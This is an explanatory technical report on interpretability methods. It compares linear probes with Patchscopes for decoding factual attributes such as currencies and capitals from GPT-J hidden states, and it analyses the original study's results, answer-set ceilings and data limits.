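# Training-free decoding and trained linear probes for reading facts from a transformer's residual stream

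## What the two methods do

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "The official currency of the United States is the", a competent model outputs "dollar", so the fact must come from the network's weights and the vectors (long lists of numbers) it computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside these networks, and they have two common ways to look for such facts in the vectors. One is to train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on the vectors, with known answers as labels. The other is to pass a vector to the model's own later layers, which turn it into words without any extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) compared the two methods directly on attributes such as a country's currency or a fruit's colour.

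### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model's layers then run in order, each adding something to the vector at every position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A hidden state is its value at one layer and one position, typically a few thousand numbers.

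Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this additive view of the architecture. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term moves information between positions. In models that generate text it only works backwards, so each position draws on itself and on earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Written out from the bottom of the stack, they give

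$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector. Whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which is why it makes sense to look for a fact halfway up the stack.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state $h_L$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives a vector $z$ with one score per token. The softmax function, $\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again.

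Facts about a subject are usually read from the hidden state at the last token of its name. In "United States", the vector at "United" is the same whether the next word is "States", "Kingdom" or "Airlines", because attention can't access later tokens. At "States", attention can bring in the earlier word. Over roughly the first half of the model's layers, MLP layers then add facts about the subject to its vector, a stage that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) call enrichment in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. In their example, the vector for Miles Davis comes to include his instrument, the trumpet, and his birthplace in Illinois, whether or not the text calls for either fact.

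### Facts as triples

The comparison of probes with Patchscopes uses facts from a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues originally built to test whether a linear map can take a model from subject to answer. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, currency, dollar). The dataset has about 11,000 triples and 47 relations, of which 26 are factual and 8 are commonsense. The other 13 concern language (such as the past tense of a verb) or social bias (such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation), and the comparison doesn't use them.

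| Relation | Group | Example | Triples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | factual | United States → dollar | 30 |
| Company CEO | factual | Microsoft → Satya Nadella | 298 |
| Plays professional sport | factual | LeBron James → basketball | 318 |
| Fruit outside colour | commonsense | banana → yellow | 30 |
| Work location | commonsense | doctor → hospital | 38 |

The relations range in size from 19 triples for presidents' birth years to 994 for people's mothers. They also differ in how many subjects share an answer. Hundreds of athletes share a few sports, while each country has its own capital.

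Each relation comes with a prompt template, such as "[subject] plays the", and the researchers keep only the triples that the model under study completes correctly. There is little point in searching a hidden state for a fact that the model never learned. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this filter left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual triples and 219 of the 374 commonsense ones.

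### The linear probe

To build a probe for currencies, one runs the model on texts that mention various countries, saves the hidden state at the last token of each name, always from the same layer, and labels each saved vector with the right currency. The probe is a logistic regression on these pairs. For a hidden state $h$ and a candidate object $o$ it computes

$$\hat p(o \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_o = \frac{e^{w_o \cdot h + b_o}}{\sum_{o' \in \Omega} e^{w_{o'} \cdot h + b_{o'}}}.$$

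$\Omega$ is the set of possible answers. The matrix $W$ has one row $w_o$ for each answer, and $b_o$ is a constant that makes some answers likelier from the start. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ labelled examples,

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(o_i \mid h_i),$$

which is large whenever the probe gives the correct object a low probability. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out, this is a convex problem, so the training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Every relation needs a probe of its own, and in practice so does every layer.

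Suppose the United States is held out of the training data and the probe is given the vector for "States" at layer 10. The probe computes a score for each candidate in $\Omega$, such as the dollar, the euro and the yen, and the highest-scoring candidate is its answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues filled $\Omega$ with the distinct objects that occur in the training examples. If no country in the training set uses the dollar, "dollar" has no row in $W$, and the probe will get the United States wrong whatever the hidden state contains.

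Köhn (2015) proved in *What's in an Embedding?* that a linear classifier divides the vector space into convex regions, exactly one per class. Suppose two vectors both score highest for the euro. Each currency's score is a linear function, so its value at any point on the line between the two vectors is a weighted average of its values at the ends. The euro's score is highest at both ends, so it is also highest everywhere between them. High accuracy on new countries therefore means that countries sharing a currency lie together in one region with flat sides, which, as Köhn remarks, is a fairly strong claim about how the space is organised.

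Köhn's paper is one of two from the same 2015 conference to which Ghandeharioun and colleagues trace probing. Both studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and have no layers to compare. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict grammatical properties, such as part of speech, gender and tense, in seven languages. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, came closer to the subject of this report by using logistic regression to predict entries in Freebase, a public knowledge base, for countries and cities that were not in the training data. Their classifier was 90% accurate on yes-or-no attributes of countries, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer, and across the whole study it reduced the baseline's error by about 30%. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" a year later, when they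 attached a separate classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points.

### Readouts that need no training

A transformer already contains one device for turning a vector into words, the unembedding matrix. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies it early. In place of the last hidden state, one takes the hidden state at some intermediate layer $\ell$ and computes

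$$p^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

Training-free decoding gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. When it is applied at each layer, the probability is often spread over many tokens at first and then narrows to the final output.

The logit lens is weak at reading facts because it is set up to give the next token. In a sentence beginning "The United States declared", the lens at "States" tends to give words that could follow the name, and there is no particular reason for "dollar" to be among them. Also, $W_U$ fits the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned map for each layer, so it is no longer training-free. The more recent Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives of the model instead.

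A Patchscope gets round the first weakness by asking a question. It inserts the hidden state into a second run of a model, on a different text, and the wording of that text determines which attribute comes out. Ghandeharioun and colleagues specify a Patchscope by five settings:

| Setting | What it determines | Value for the currency question |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompt $T$ | the text of the second run | "The official currency of x" |
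| Target position $i^*$ | the token whose vector the patch replaces | "x", the last token |
| Mapping $f$ | any change to the vector on the way | none (the identity function) |
| Decoder model $M^*$ | the model that performs the second run | GPT-J again |
| Target layer $\ell^*$ | the layer at which the replacement happens | any single layer, for instance 5 |

(The paper's name for $M^*$ is the "target model". Work on trained decoders, models that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about hidden states, gives that name to the model under inspection.)

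The same vector for "States" now goes through the following steps.

1. Run GPT-J on a sentence that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at "States" from the source layer, here layer 10.
2. Start a second run on "The official currency of x". This text does not mention the United States.
3. When the second run reaches layer 5, overwrite the hidden state at "x" with the saved vector.
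4. Let layers 6 and up run as usual, generate a short continuation, and check whether "dollar" occurs in it.

From layer 6 onwards, attention at the position of "x" can combine the inserted vector with the words "official currency of", and the MLP layers can contribute whatever they normally would for a country at that position. Everything else in the second run comes from the target prompt, so the first sentence can contribute to a correct continuation only through the inserted vector. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction to the method, uses Spain in the same way to extract its largest city and its currency.

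The replacement is incomplete because, below the target layer, the position still holds the vectors of the literal token "x", and attention can draw on them as the model generates further words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When they patched the name "Paris Hilton" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, the generated text first described pasta, then the hotel chain, then the right person, and from layer 7 on it described x as a placeholder or a variable.

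The logit lens is a special case of this scheme, with the identity as its mapping and the last layer as its target layer. There is no attention after the patch, so the wording of the target prompt does not affect the result. The linear probe does not fit the scheme because it uses weights from outside the model.

The two methods differ in how a researcher specifies what to read. A probe's labels define the relation, so changing from currencies to capitals means collecting new labels and training again. With a Patchscope, it means changing a few words of the prompt. A Patchscope also doesn't need a list of possible answers beforehand. In one demonstration, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt made of short descriptions ("Syria: Country in the Middle East", and so on) and patched in the vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each early layer of Vicuna 13B.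 Layers 1 and 2 gave a country in the United Kingdom, layer 5 a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 Diana herself. A researcher designing a probe would be unlikely to include the country and the title among its classes. The drawback is that the second run does a lot of its own computation, on an input unlike anything in the model's training. Barez and colleagues consider this mismatch a key limitation because it can distort or lose what the vector contained.

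### Stored, separable, computable

Suppose both methods return "dollar" for the vector at "States". That result is compatible with several quite different states of affairs.

The vector may *store* the fact, meaning that some layer has already retrieved the currency and added a component for it. That component would be different if the model had learned that Americans use pesos. The fact may be *linearly separable* in the vector, meaning that some $W$ and $b$ give the right currency the highest score, including for countries outside the training set. Or the fact may only be *computable* from the vector, by a procedure that uses information the vector lacks. For example, if the vector identifies the country but contains nothing about money, a decoder that knows each country's currency can still produce the answer.

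Measuring information does not settle which of these holds. Each country in the dataset has one currency, so the currency is a function of the country, $o = g(s)$. A hidden state that identifies $s$ therefore also determines $o$, and its mutual information with the currency is as high as it can be, even at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved the currency. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump, which shows the same picture as raw computer code. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph is useful to someone standing near the lion. The data processing inequality implies that later layers of a network cannot add information about the input. Yet in the image network ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, because the layers had put the information into a form that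 a linear classifier can use.

A fact can also be separable without being stored. Gupta and colleagues found that word vectors predict countries' telephone codes very well, but these codes follow geography. Those beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe, so the classifier could get the codes roughly right from location alone. It did worse than the baseline on countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow the alphabet. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not show whether the model uses what the probe found. The fact may also be present when a probe fails. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear map that worked for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly when prompted.

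Patchscopes test whether a fact can be computed from a vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the vector stored the fact. If the vector for "States" comes from a very early layer, it may do little more than identify the country, and the decoder's MLP layers then retrieve the dollar as they would for the written name. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes with nonlinear layers, which can compute a property from a vector that does not encode it. The concern is greater when the decoder is a larger model than the one being inspected, because the currency may come from the decoder's weights even if the smaller model never learned it.

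## Twelve tasks on GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues presented the original comparison of the two methods in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took facts that GPT-J can state, saved hidden states from passages that mention the subjects, and counted how often a Patchscope and a linear probe recovered the object. The paper also covers next-token prediction with four models, but it compares Patchscopes with probes only on GPT-J, a 2021 model that is old and small by current standards.

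### From 33 relations to twelve

The pool consisted of 33 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, 8 commonsense and 25 of the 26 factual ones. For each triple, the researchers gave GPT-J a prompt that stated the relation and named the subject, had it generate up to 20 tokens, and kept the triple only if the object appeared in the output. Hernandez and colleagues had been stricter, requiring the object to appear immediately after the prompt.

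Because of this filter, GPT-J gets every remaining fact right when the prompt includes the subject's name, so a method that scores 50% misses half of the facts GPT-J can output.

To obtain hidden states for each subject, the researchers sampled five passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each one to a window of random length, at most 20 tokens, that contained the subject's name. The passage did not have to relate to the fact. In an example from the conference slides of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the source text is a fragment of a sentence about returning the baseball player Thurman Munson to his team, and the target prompt is "In their sport, the position played by x". GPT-J's continuation mentions the Yankees and then gives the correct answer, "catcher", although neither word appears in the fragment.

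Next, they dropped every relation with fewer than 15 examples. Five commonsense and seven factual tasks remained, with 1,453 datapoints in total, one for each subject-object pair. A few large tasks account for most of them. By Hernandez and colleagues' counts, GPT-J correctly names the makers of about 366 products but the currencies of only about 19 countries. Six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 datapoints.

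The minimum of 15 doesn't explain every missing relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J correctly gives the continent of roughly 800 landmarks and the native language of roughly 720 people, yet neither relation is among the twelve. Perhaps many of these subjects are too obscure to occur in WikiText. The omission is unfortunate because many subjects share a few answers in these relations, so a probe would have plenty of examples to train on.

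### Running and scoring the two methods

For the Patchscope, the researchers wrote one target prompt per relation. GPT-J has 28 layers, and they tried each of them as the source layer with each as the target layer, which makes 784 combinations for a single passage. A source layer gets credit for a fact if the object appears in the generated text for at least one target layer. With $G_i(\ell,\ell^*)$ for the text of up to 20 tokens that GPT-J generates for example $i$, the score for a task is

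$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Patchscope}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists\,\ell^* : o_i \in G_i(\ell,\ell^*)\,\big].$$

They trained the probes, one per layer and task, with three-fold cross-validation because so many tasks were small: they split the examples into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. The probe is right if its highest-scoring class is the object,

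$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{o\in\Omega}\hat p_\ell(o\mid h_i^{\ell}) = o_i\Big].$$

The Patchscope therefore has 28 attempts at each vector and the probe has one, which favours the Patchscope.

Both formulas average over all source layers, including layers where nobody would expect the method to work. The 51% score for currencies is therefore lower than a researcher would get at a well-chosen layer.

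### The scores

| Task | Group | Linear probe (%) | Patchscope (%) | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit inside colour | commonsense | 37.4 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 18.7 | neither |
| Fruit outside colour | commonsense | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 | Patchscope |
| Object superclass | commonsense | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | probe |
| Substance phase | commonsense | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 | Patchscope |
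| Task done by tool | commonsense | 10.1 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 13.2 | Patchscope |
| Company CEO | factual | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 | Patchscope |
| Country currency | factual | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 | Patchscope |
| Food from country | factual | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 | Patchscope |
| Plays position in sport | factual | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 | neither |
| Plays professional sport | factual | 53.8 ± 10.3 | 46.3 ± 14.2 | neither |
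| Product by company | factual | 58.9 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 10.7 | neither |
| Star constellation | factual | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 | neither |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across source layers. The Patchscope's accuracy barely varies with depth for substance phase (whether something is a solid, a liquid or a gas), but it varies a great deal for the inside colour of fruit.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues summarise the table as showing that the Patchscope is significantly more accurate than the probe on six tasks, significantly less accurate on one, and comparable on the other five. For each task, they ran one t-test on the two methods' accuracies at each layer, although neighbouring layers are far from independent. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. The Patchscope's six wins have $p < 10^{-5}$, and the probe's win on object superclass has $p < 10^{-4}$.

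The size of the Patchscope's lead over the probe depends heavily on a few tasks. The unweighted averages over all twelve are 55.5% for the Patchscope and 38.0% for the probe. But the probe scores below 20% on four tasks (tools, chief executives, currencies and national foods), and without them the averages are 57.0% and 52.3%. The Patchscope isn't especially accurate on those four, scoring between 48% and 64%, so the gap there is mainly due to the probe's low accuracy. The probe gets more than half of the facts right on five tasks, and the Patchscope is significantly ahead on only one of them, substance phase.

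On star constellations, by contrast, both methods score about 18%, so each misses more than four fifths of the constellations that GPT-J can name when given the star's name. A low score for both methods is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that the Patchscope can use the model's nonlinear layers to capture relations too complex for a linear classifier. This would explain the large gaps for chief executives and tools. Hernandez and colleagues found that their linear maps failed on chief executives and also differed clearly from the model on tools. But the gaps could also arise because the probe had too few examples to learn from, and the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

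In an April 2024 Google Research blog post, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote that the Patchscope "significantly outperforms other techniques" at reading facts, which is true for half of the twelve tasks. Hussein and colleagues call it "a viable alternative to probing classifiers", which seems closer to what the results support.

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with an extra decimal place, and its results match the main table, apart from rounding, on eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception is object superclass, where the appendix gives 68.9% for the probe and 55.7% for the Patchscope, while the main table gives 65.6% and 54.8%. The probe wins in both, by 13.2 points in the appendix and 10.8 in the main table, but the two pairs of figures must come from different runs or selections of data.

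### Seven tasks on which the probe scores zero

The appendix also has seven tasks that the main table leaves out, and the probe's accuracy is exactly zero at every layer on all seven.

| Task | Linear probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country largest city | 0 | 67.8 ± 11.5 |
| Task done by person | 0 | 63.0 ± 16.5 |
| Country capital city | 0 | 61.6 ± 14.1 |
| Superhero archnemesis | 0 | 41.7 ± 18.7 |
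| Superhero person | 0 | 28.3 ± 14.1 |
| Person father | 0 | 25.3 ± 8.4 |
| Work location | 0 | 13.6 ± 9.4 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues say they excluded tasks where the probe fails completely for lack of training examples, and they put the limit at 15 datapoints. A lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole reason. Hernandez and colleagues count about 206 people whose fathers GPT-J can name, and about 50 correct answers for the "superhero person" relation. For capitals, largest cities and fathers, almost every subject has its own answer, so the probe usually has no class for the right answer to a held-out example.

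Leaving these rows out of the headline result was fair. Including them would have given the Patchscope 13 wins in 19 tasks, seven of them against a method that could not score. With the Patchscope, GPT-J can produce a country's capital from the vector for the country's name in an arbitrary passage about 62% of the time, averaged over source layers. The same procedure gives a workplace for an occupation only 14% of the time. Since GPT-J passed the written version of both questions, the difference must come from the patching or from how the vectors represent occupations and countries.

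### How accuracy changes with depth

The results follow a fairly regular pattern across source layers that the averages hide. The Patchscope consistently outperforms the probe in early layers and matches or outperforms it in middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it does worse are in late layers. The interactive article by Hussein and colleagues shows eight tasks. The Patchscope does better in the early layers on seven of them, and the probe does better in some later layers on four.

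The paper's main text plots two relations in detail: currencies, with 83 source prompts and 14 possible answers, and tasks done by tools, with 54 prompts and 12 answers. On both, the Patchscope is more accurate than the probe at every layer, although its accuracy declines in the later layers. These are two of its strongest tasks, so its lead in the late layers is not typical. On a task like professional sports, where the averages are 46.3% and 53.8%, an early lead and a late deficit can partly cancel, so methods with "comparable" averages can still differ at a given layer.

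In their slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the probe may do better in late layers when it has few classes to choose from and the relation is easy and close to linearly separable. The table fits this reasonably well. The probe has the higher average on object superclass, position in a sport and professional sport, and each of these tasks sorts many subjects into a limited number of categories.

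Once the vector identifies the subject, the layers after the patch can look up the answer, so the early lead does not show when GPT-J itself retrieves a fact. With early source and target layers, almost all of the layers are available for this lookup, while the probe has to find the answer in the vector itself.

The decoder's contribution can also cause errors. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that models described broccoli as green after the source text had called it purple. The twelve tasks could not have revealed this problem, because the familiar answer is always correct in those tasks.

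### Why late source layers do worse

Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the late decline to language models being trained to predict the next token. Near the final layers, the vector at "States" has to become a prediction of the word after "States". If the passage continues "declared war", the country's currency doesn't help with that prediction. On their account, later vectors give more and more weight to the continuation, and facts about the subject become harder to recover in the second run.

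Another experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. It estimated the model's final next-token prediction from intermediate vectors, using a target prompt that only has the model repeat a word ("cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?"). Every method did poorly in the first ten layers. From layer 10 upwards, this Patchscope beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, with the largest gains around layers 18 to 22. Information about the next token can therefore be read well before the final layer.

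The most direct evidence comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who tested GPT-J on the relation between athletes and their sports. Their linear map reproduced the model's answers well when they took the subject's vector from layers 7 to 17, but its accuracy fell sharply after that. They then removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, leaving bare pairs such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", so that the sport was the next token after the name. With these prompts, accuracy kept improving in the later layers. The subject and the fact are the same in both prompts, and only the usefulness of the fact for predicting the next token differs. This is good evidence for the shift, though it concerns a linear map derived from the model's own computation and not a Patchscope.

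Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch" in which the model erases the information about the relation to make room for the next word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think the information may instead survive in a form that the second run can't easily use. The probe's results favour the second explanation on at least some tasks, because a probe trained on late vectors can beat the Patchscope there only if those vectors still contain something that predicts the answer. Each probe also learns the format of its own layer, whereas the Patchscope inserts a late vector unchanged into a model that may need a different format. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose replacing the identity mapping with a more expressive one for late layers, but leave that for future work.

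### Why late target layers do worse

To separate the effects of the two layers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew a heatmap of success rates for each task, with the source layer on the horizontal axis and the target layer on the vertical axis. Accuracy is highest in the lower left quadrant, where both layers are early or in the middle. It drops in the right half, where the source layer is late, as expected from the shift towards the next token. It also drops in the top half, where the target layer is late. This second drop needs another explanation, because the same saved vector gives higher accuracy when it is inserted at an earlier target layer.

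Their explanation is contamination from the placeholder "x", which gets worse when the patch is at a later layer. The first generated token comes from the patched position itself, so the saved vector affects it directly. Every later token gets information from that position through attention. If the patch is at layer 20 of 28, that information comes from "x" in the first 20 layers and from the patched vector only in the last eight. With a patch at layer 5, "x" affects only the first five layers and the patched vector affects the other 23.

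The later tokens matter because target prompts like "The official currency of x" naturally continue with "is the", so "dollar" will usually be the third generated token at the earliest.

Hernandez and colleagues call the same mechanism "leakage". They edited a subject's vector at a single layer so that GPT-J would give a different object, such as a guitar instead of a trumpet for Miles Davis. All their interventions became less effective at deeper layers, even when they replaced the whole vector with another subject's. The layers below the edit still held the original subject, and attention could carry it to later positions. They suggest leakage as a possible cause of the drop but did not isolate it.

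There may be a second cause. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), the researchers asked several models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors for "Italy" at one layer with those for "France" from another prompt. In each model, this changed the answer to Paris up to a clear transition point, after which the answer stayed Rome, presumably because later positions had already taken in the relevant information from the country's name. In the GPT-J experiment nothing follows "x" in the prompt, so this can't happen in quite the same way. But a late patch also leaves few layers, and at the last layer none, in which to combine the vector with the question and retrieve an answer. Hussein and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that by the late target layers the model has moved on from interpreting its input to producing output.

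Both causes would lower accuracy towards the top, so the GPT-J heatmaps can't be used to tell them apart. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, patching several layers or several tokens at once, which would leave less of the "x" behind. For practical use, Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer as source and target, and putting the placeholder late in the prompt.

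## How training data, answer sets and scoring shape the result

The linear probe can only give answers that appear in its training folds. No two countries share a capital, so the probe could not have scored above zero on countries' capitals, whatever GPT-J's vectors contained. The same limit affects several of the twelve main tasks less severely. Other parts of the design, such as the scoring rule, also affect the gap between the two methods.

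### Answers missing from the training folds

Suppose that $m$ subjects in a task share an object, and that whole subjects go into the three folds at random. When one of these subjects is in the test fold, the probe has a class for the right answer only if at least one of the other $m-1$ is in a training fold. Each of them lands in the test fold with a probability of about 1/3, so the object is available with probability

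$$a(m) \approx 1-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m-1}.$$

This is 0 for $m=1$, 0.67 for $m=2$, 0.89 for $m=3$ and 0.96 for $m=4$. (In small tasks with equal folds, the true values are slightly higher. With 18 subjects, the figure for $m=2$ is 0.71.) The average over all $N$ facts in a task is the highest accuracy that even a perfect classifier could expect:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o} m_o\, a(m_o),$$

where $m_o$ is the number of subjects with object $o$.

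For capitals and largest cities, every $m_o$ is 1 and $C$ is zero. For fathers, only siblings can raise it.

The probe's 5.0% on chief executives probably has the same cause. An executive can count towards $C$ only by running two companies in the data, as Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. GPT-J names about 90 chief executives correctly by Hernandez and colleagues' count. If ten of those 90 companies shared their executive with one other company, $C$ would be 7.4%, and a score of 5.0% would be two thirds of the maximum. The relation may well be hard for linear methods anyway, but the probe's score is almost no evidence of that. The better evidence is that Hernandez and colleagues' linear map also failed on chief executives, even though it can output any token in the vocabulary and so isn't subject to this ceiling.

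The ceiling $C$ can be estimated for currencies. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used 83 source prompts with 14 possible answers, which makes about 17 countries at five passages per country. With these numbers, $C$ depends little on how the countries share currencies. It is 22.7% if four countries use one currency and the rest have their own, and 23.5% if three currencies have two countries each. The probe's 17.7% would then be about three quarters of the ceiling, and the Patchscope's 51.0% more than twice what any probe could have reached. However, the estimate is sensitive to the number of countries. If there were 20 countries, some with fewer than five passages, $C$ would be between 35% and 40%.

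The 54 prompts and 12 answers for tools allow a much wider range of values for $C$. With 13 subjects, $C$ would be about 10%, almost exactly the probe's score, but with 30 subjects it would be above 60%.

Missing answers can't explain every low score. There are only 88 constellations, and GPT-J names the right one for about 276 stars, so $C$ must be at least 68% even if one constellation had most of the stars, yet the probe scored 17.5%. Since the Patchscope did no better, the vectors for star names in arbitrary passages may contain little that either method can use.

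### Passages about the same subject

This assumes that the five passages about a country stay together in one fold. Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not say how they assigned passages to folds. If they assigned each passage separately, a test passage about France would have another French passage in the training folds with probability $1-(1/3)^4$, or 98.8%. The probe would then have a class for Paris. It could get the answer right just by matching the vector to the other vectors for France, without using any regularity across countries, so high accuracy would show only that the hidden state identifies the country.

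The scores suggest that this did not happen. A probe that had seen four other passages about each country should do well on capitals, but it scored exactly zero at every layer. It should also have scored far more than the 5% it got on chief executives. Keeping all of a subject's passages in the same fold would produce this pattern, and so would averaging them into a single vector. The zeros aren't proof, because software that records a failed fit as zero would produce them too. The workplace score is also a reason for some caution. Doctors and nurses both work in hospitals, so the ceiling for that task is probably above zero, but the probe still scored zero. Perhaps there were too few usable examples for it to learn anything.

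### More dimensions than examples

A GPT-J hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a probe with 14 classes has $14 \times 4{,}097 = 57{,}358$ adjustable weights, including one constant per class. Three-fold cross-validation leaves about 55 of the 83 currency prompts to train them on. The tools probe has 49,164 weights and 36 training prompts.

With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly. For each class, the 55 training vectors give 55 equations in 4,097 unknowns, which have a solution unless the vectors are degenerate. The probe would reach 100% on its training data even if the currencies were shuffled among the countries, so only accuracy on held-out countries is informative. The training problem is convex, but that helps little because many solutions fit equally well. Without a penalty on large weights, no solution is best, because scaling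 up a perfect solution always lowers the loss further.

Regularisation settles the choice by adding a penalty such as $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss. Each row of $W$ is then a weighted sum of the training vectors. These vectors span at most 55 of the 4,096 dimensions, so any part of a new country's vector outside that span has no effect on the probe's answer. The training data is more limited than the number 55 suggests, because the prompts cover only about 11 countries. Five passages about Japan help the probe discount differences between passages, but they provide little information about what countries with the same currency have in common.

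A trained linear method can fail for lack of data even when a good linear map exists for the relation. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a linear regression to eight examples, to predict the object's vector from the subject's, and compared it with a linear map they computed by averaging the model's derivatives over the same number of examples. The regression reproduced the model's answers less often, although both methods produce a matrix and a constant. Each derivative describes how the output responds to changes in every direction, whereas each regression example supplies a single input and output.

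Linear classifiers can also do much better on GPT-J than the 38% that the probe averaged over the twelve tasks. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) used the same dataset and reported 75% for a linear support vector machine, another standard linear classifier. A method that derives a direction for each object from Hernandez and colleagues' maps reached 81%, and averaging the training vectors for each object gave 73%. The facts and layers may differ from those in the Patchscope study, so the gap between 38% and 75% can't be attributed entirely to training data. Still, the higher results make it hard to treat 38% as the limit of linear methods on this model.

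The number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on the number of possible answers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a model needed an external tool, a question with two answers. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, 90 labelled examples gave 0.81 to 0.89, and 900 gave 0.89 to 0.96. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred examples. Results were stable for $\lambda$ from 10 to 10,000 and fell modestly outside that range. The currency probe had about four training prompts per answer, mostly from one country, which also leaves very little data for choosing $\lambda$.

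A few examples can be enough to train a probe for a yes-or-no question. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained probes on between one and ten positive examples. Doubling the positives with text from GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but adding enough generated text to multiply them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of that text. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positives, though the trend was not fully consistent. A six-billion-parameter model may therefore be a relatively poor choice for testing probes on little data. These findings would not help a probe identify a capital missing from its training answers, because synthetic passages about Germany still don't give it a class for Paris.

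Theory is less useful as a guide to dataset size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, start from a standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy of the trained classifier is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best classifier in the set $\mathcal{F}$, given $n$ training examples. For 4,096 dimensions, $\delta = 10^{-8}$ and a margin of five percentage points, they arrive at 40,000 examples. But they take the number of possible classifiers to be $2^{32}\times 4{,}097$, and 4,097 independent 32-bit weights allow $(2^{32})^{4097}$. With that number the bound requires about 73 million examples, which is obviously far more than probes need in practice. It is a worst-case guarantee that ignores any structure in the vectors.

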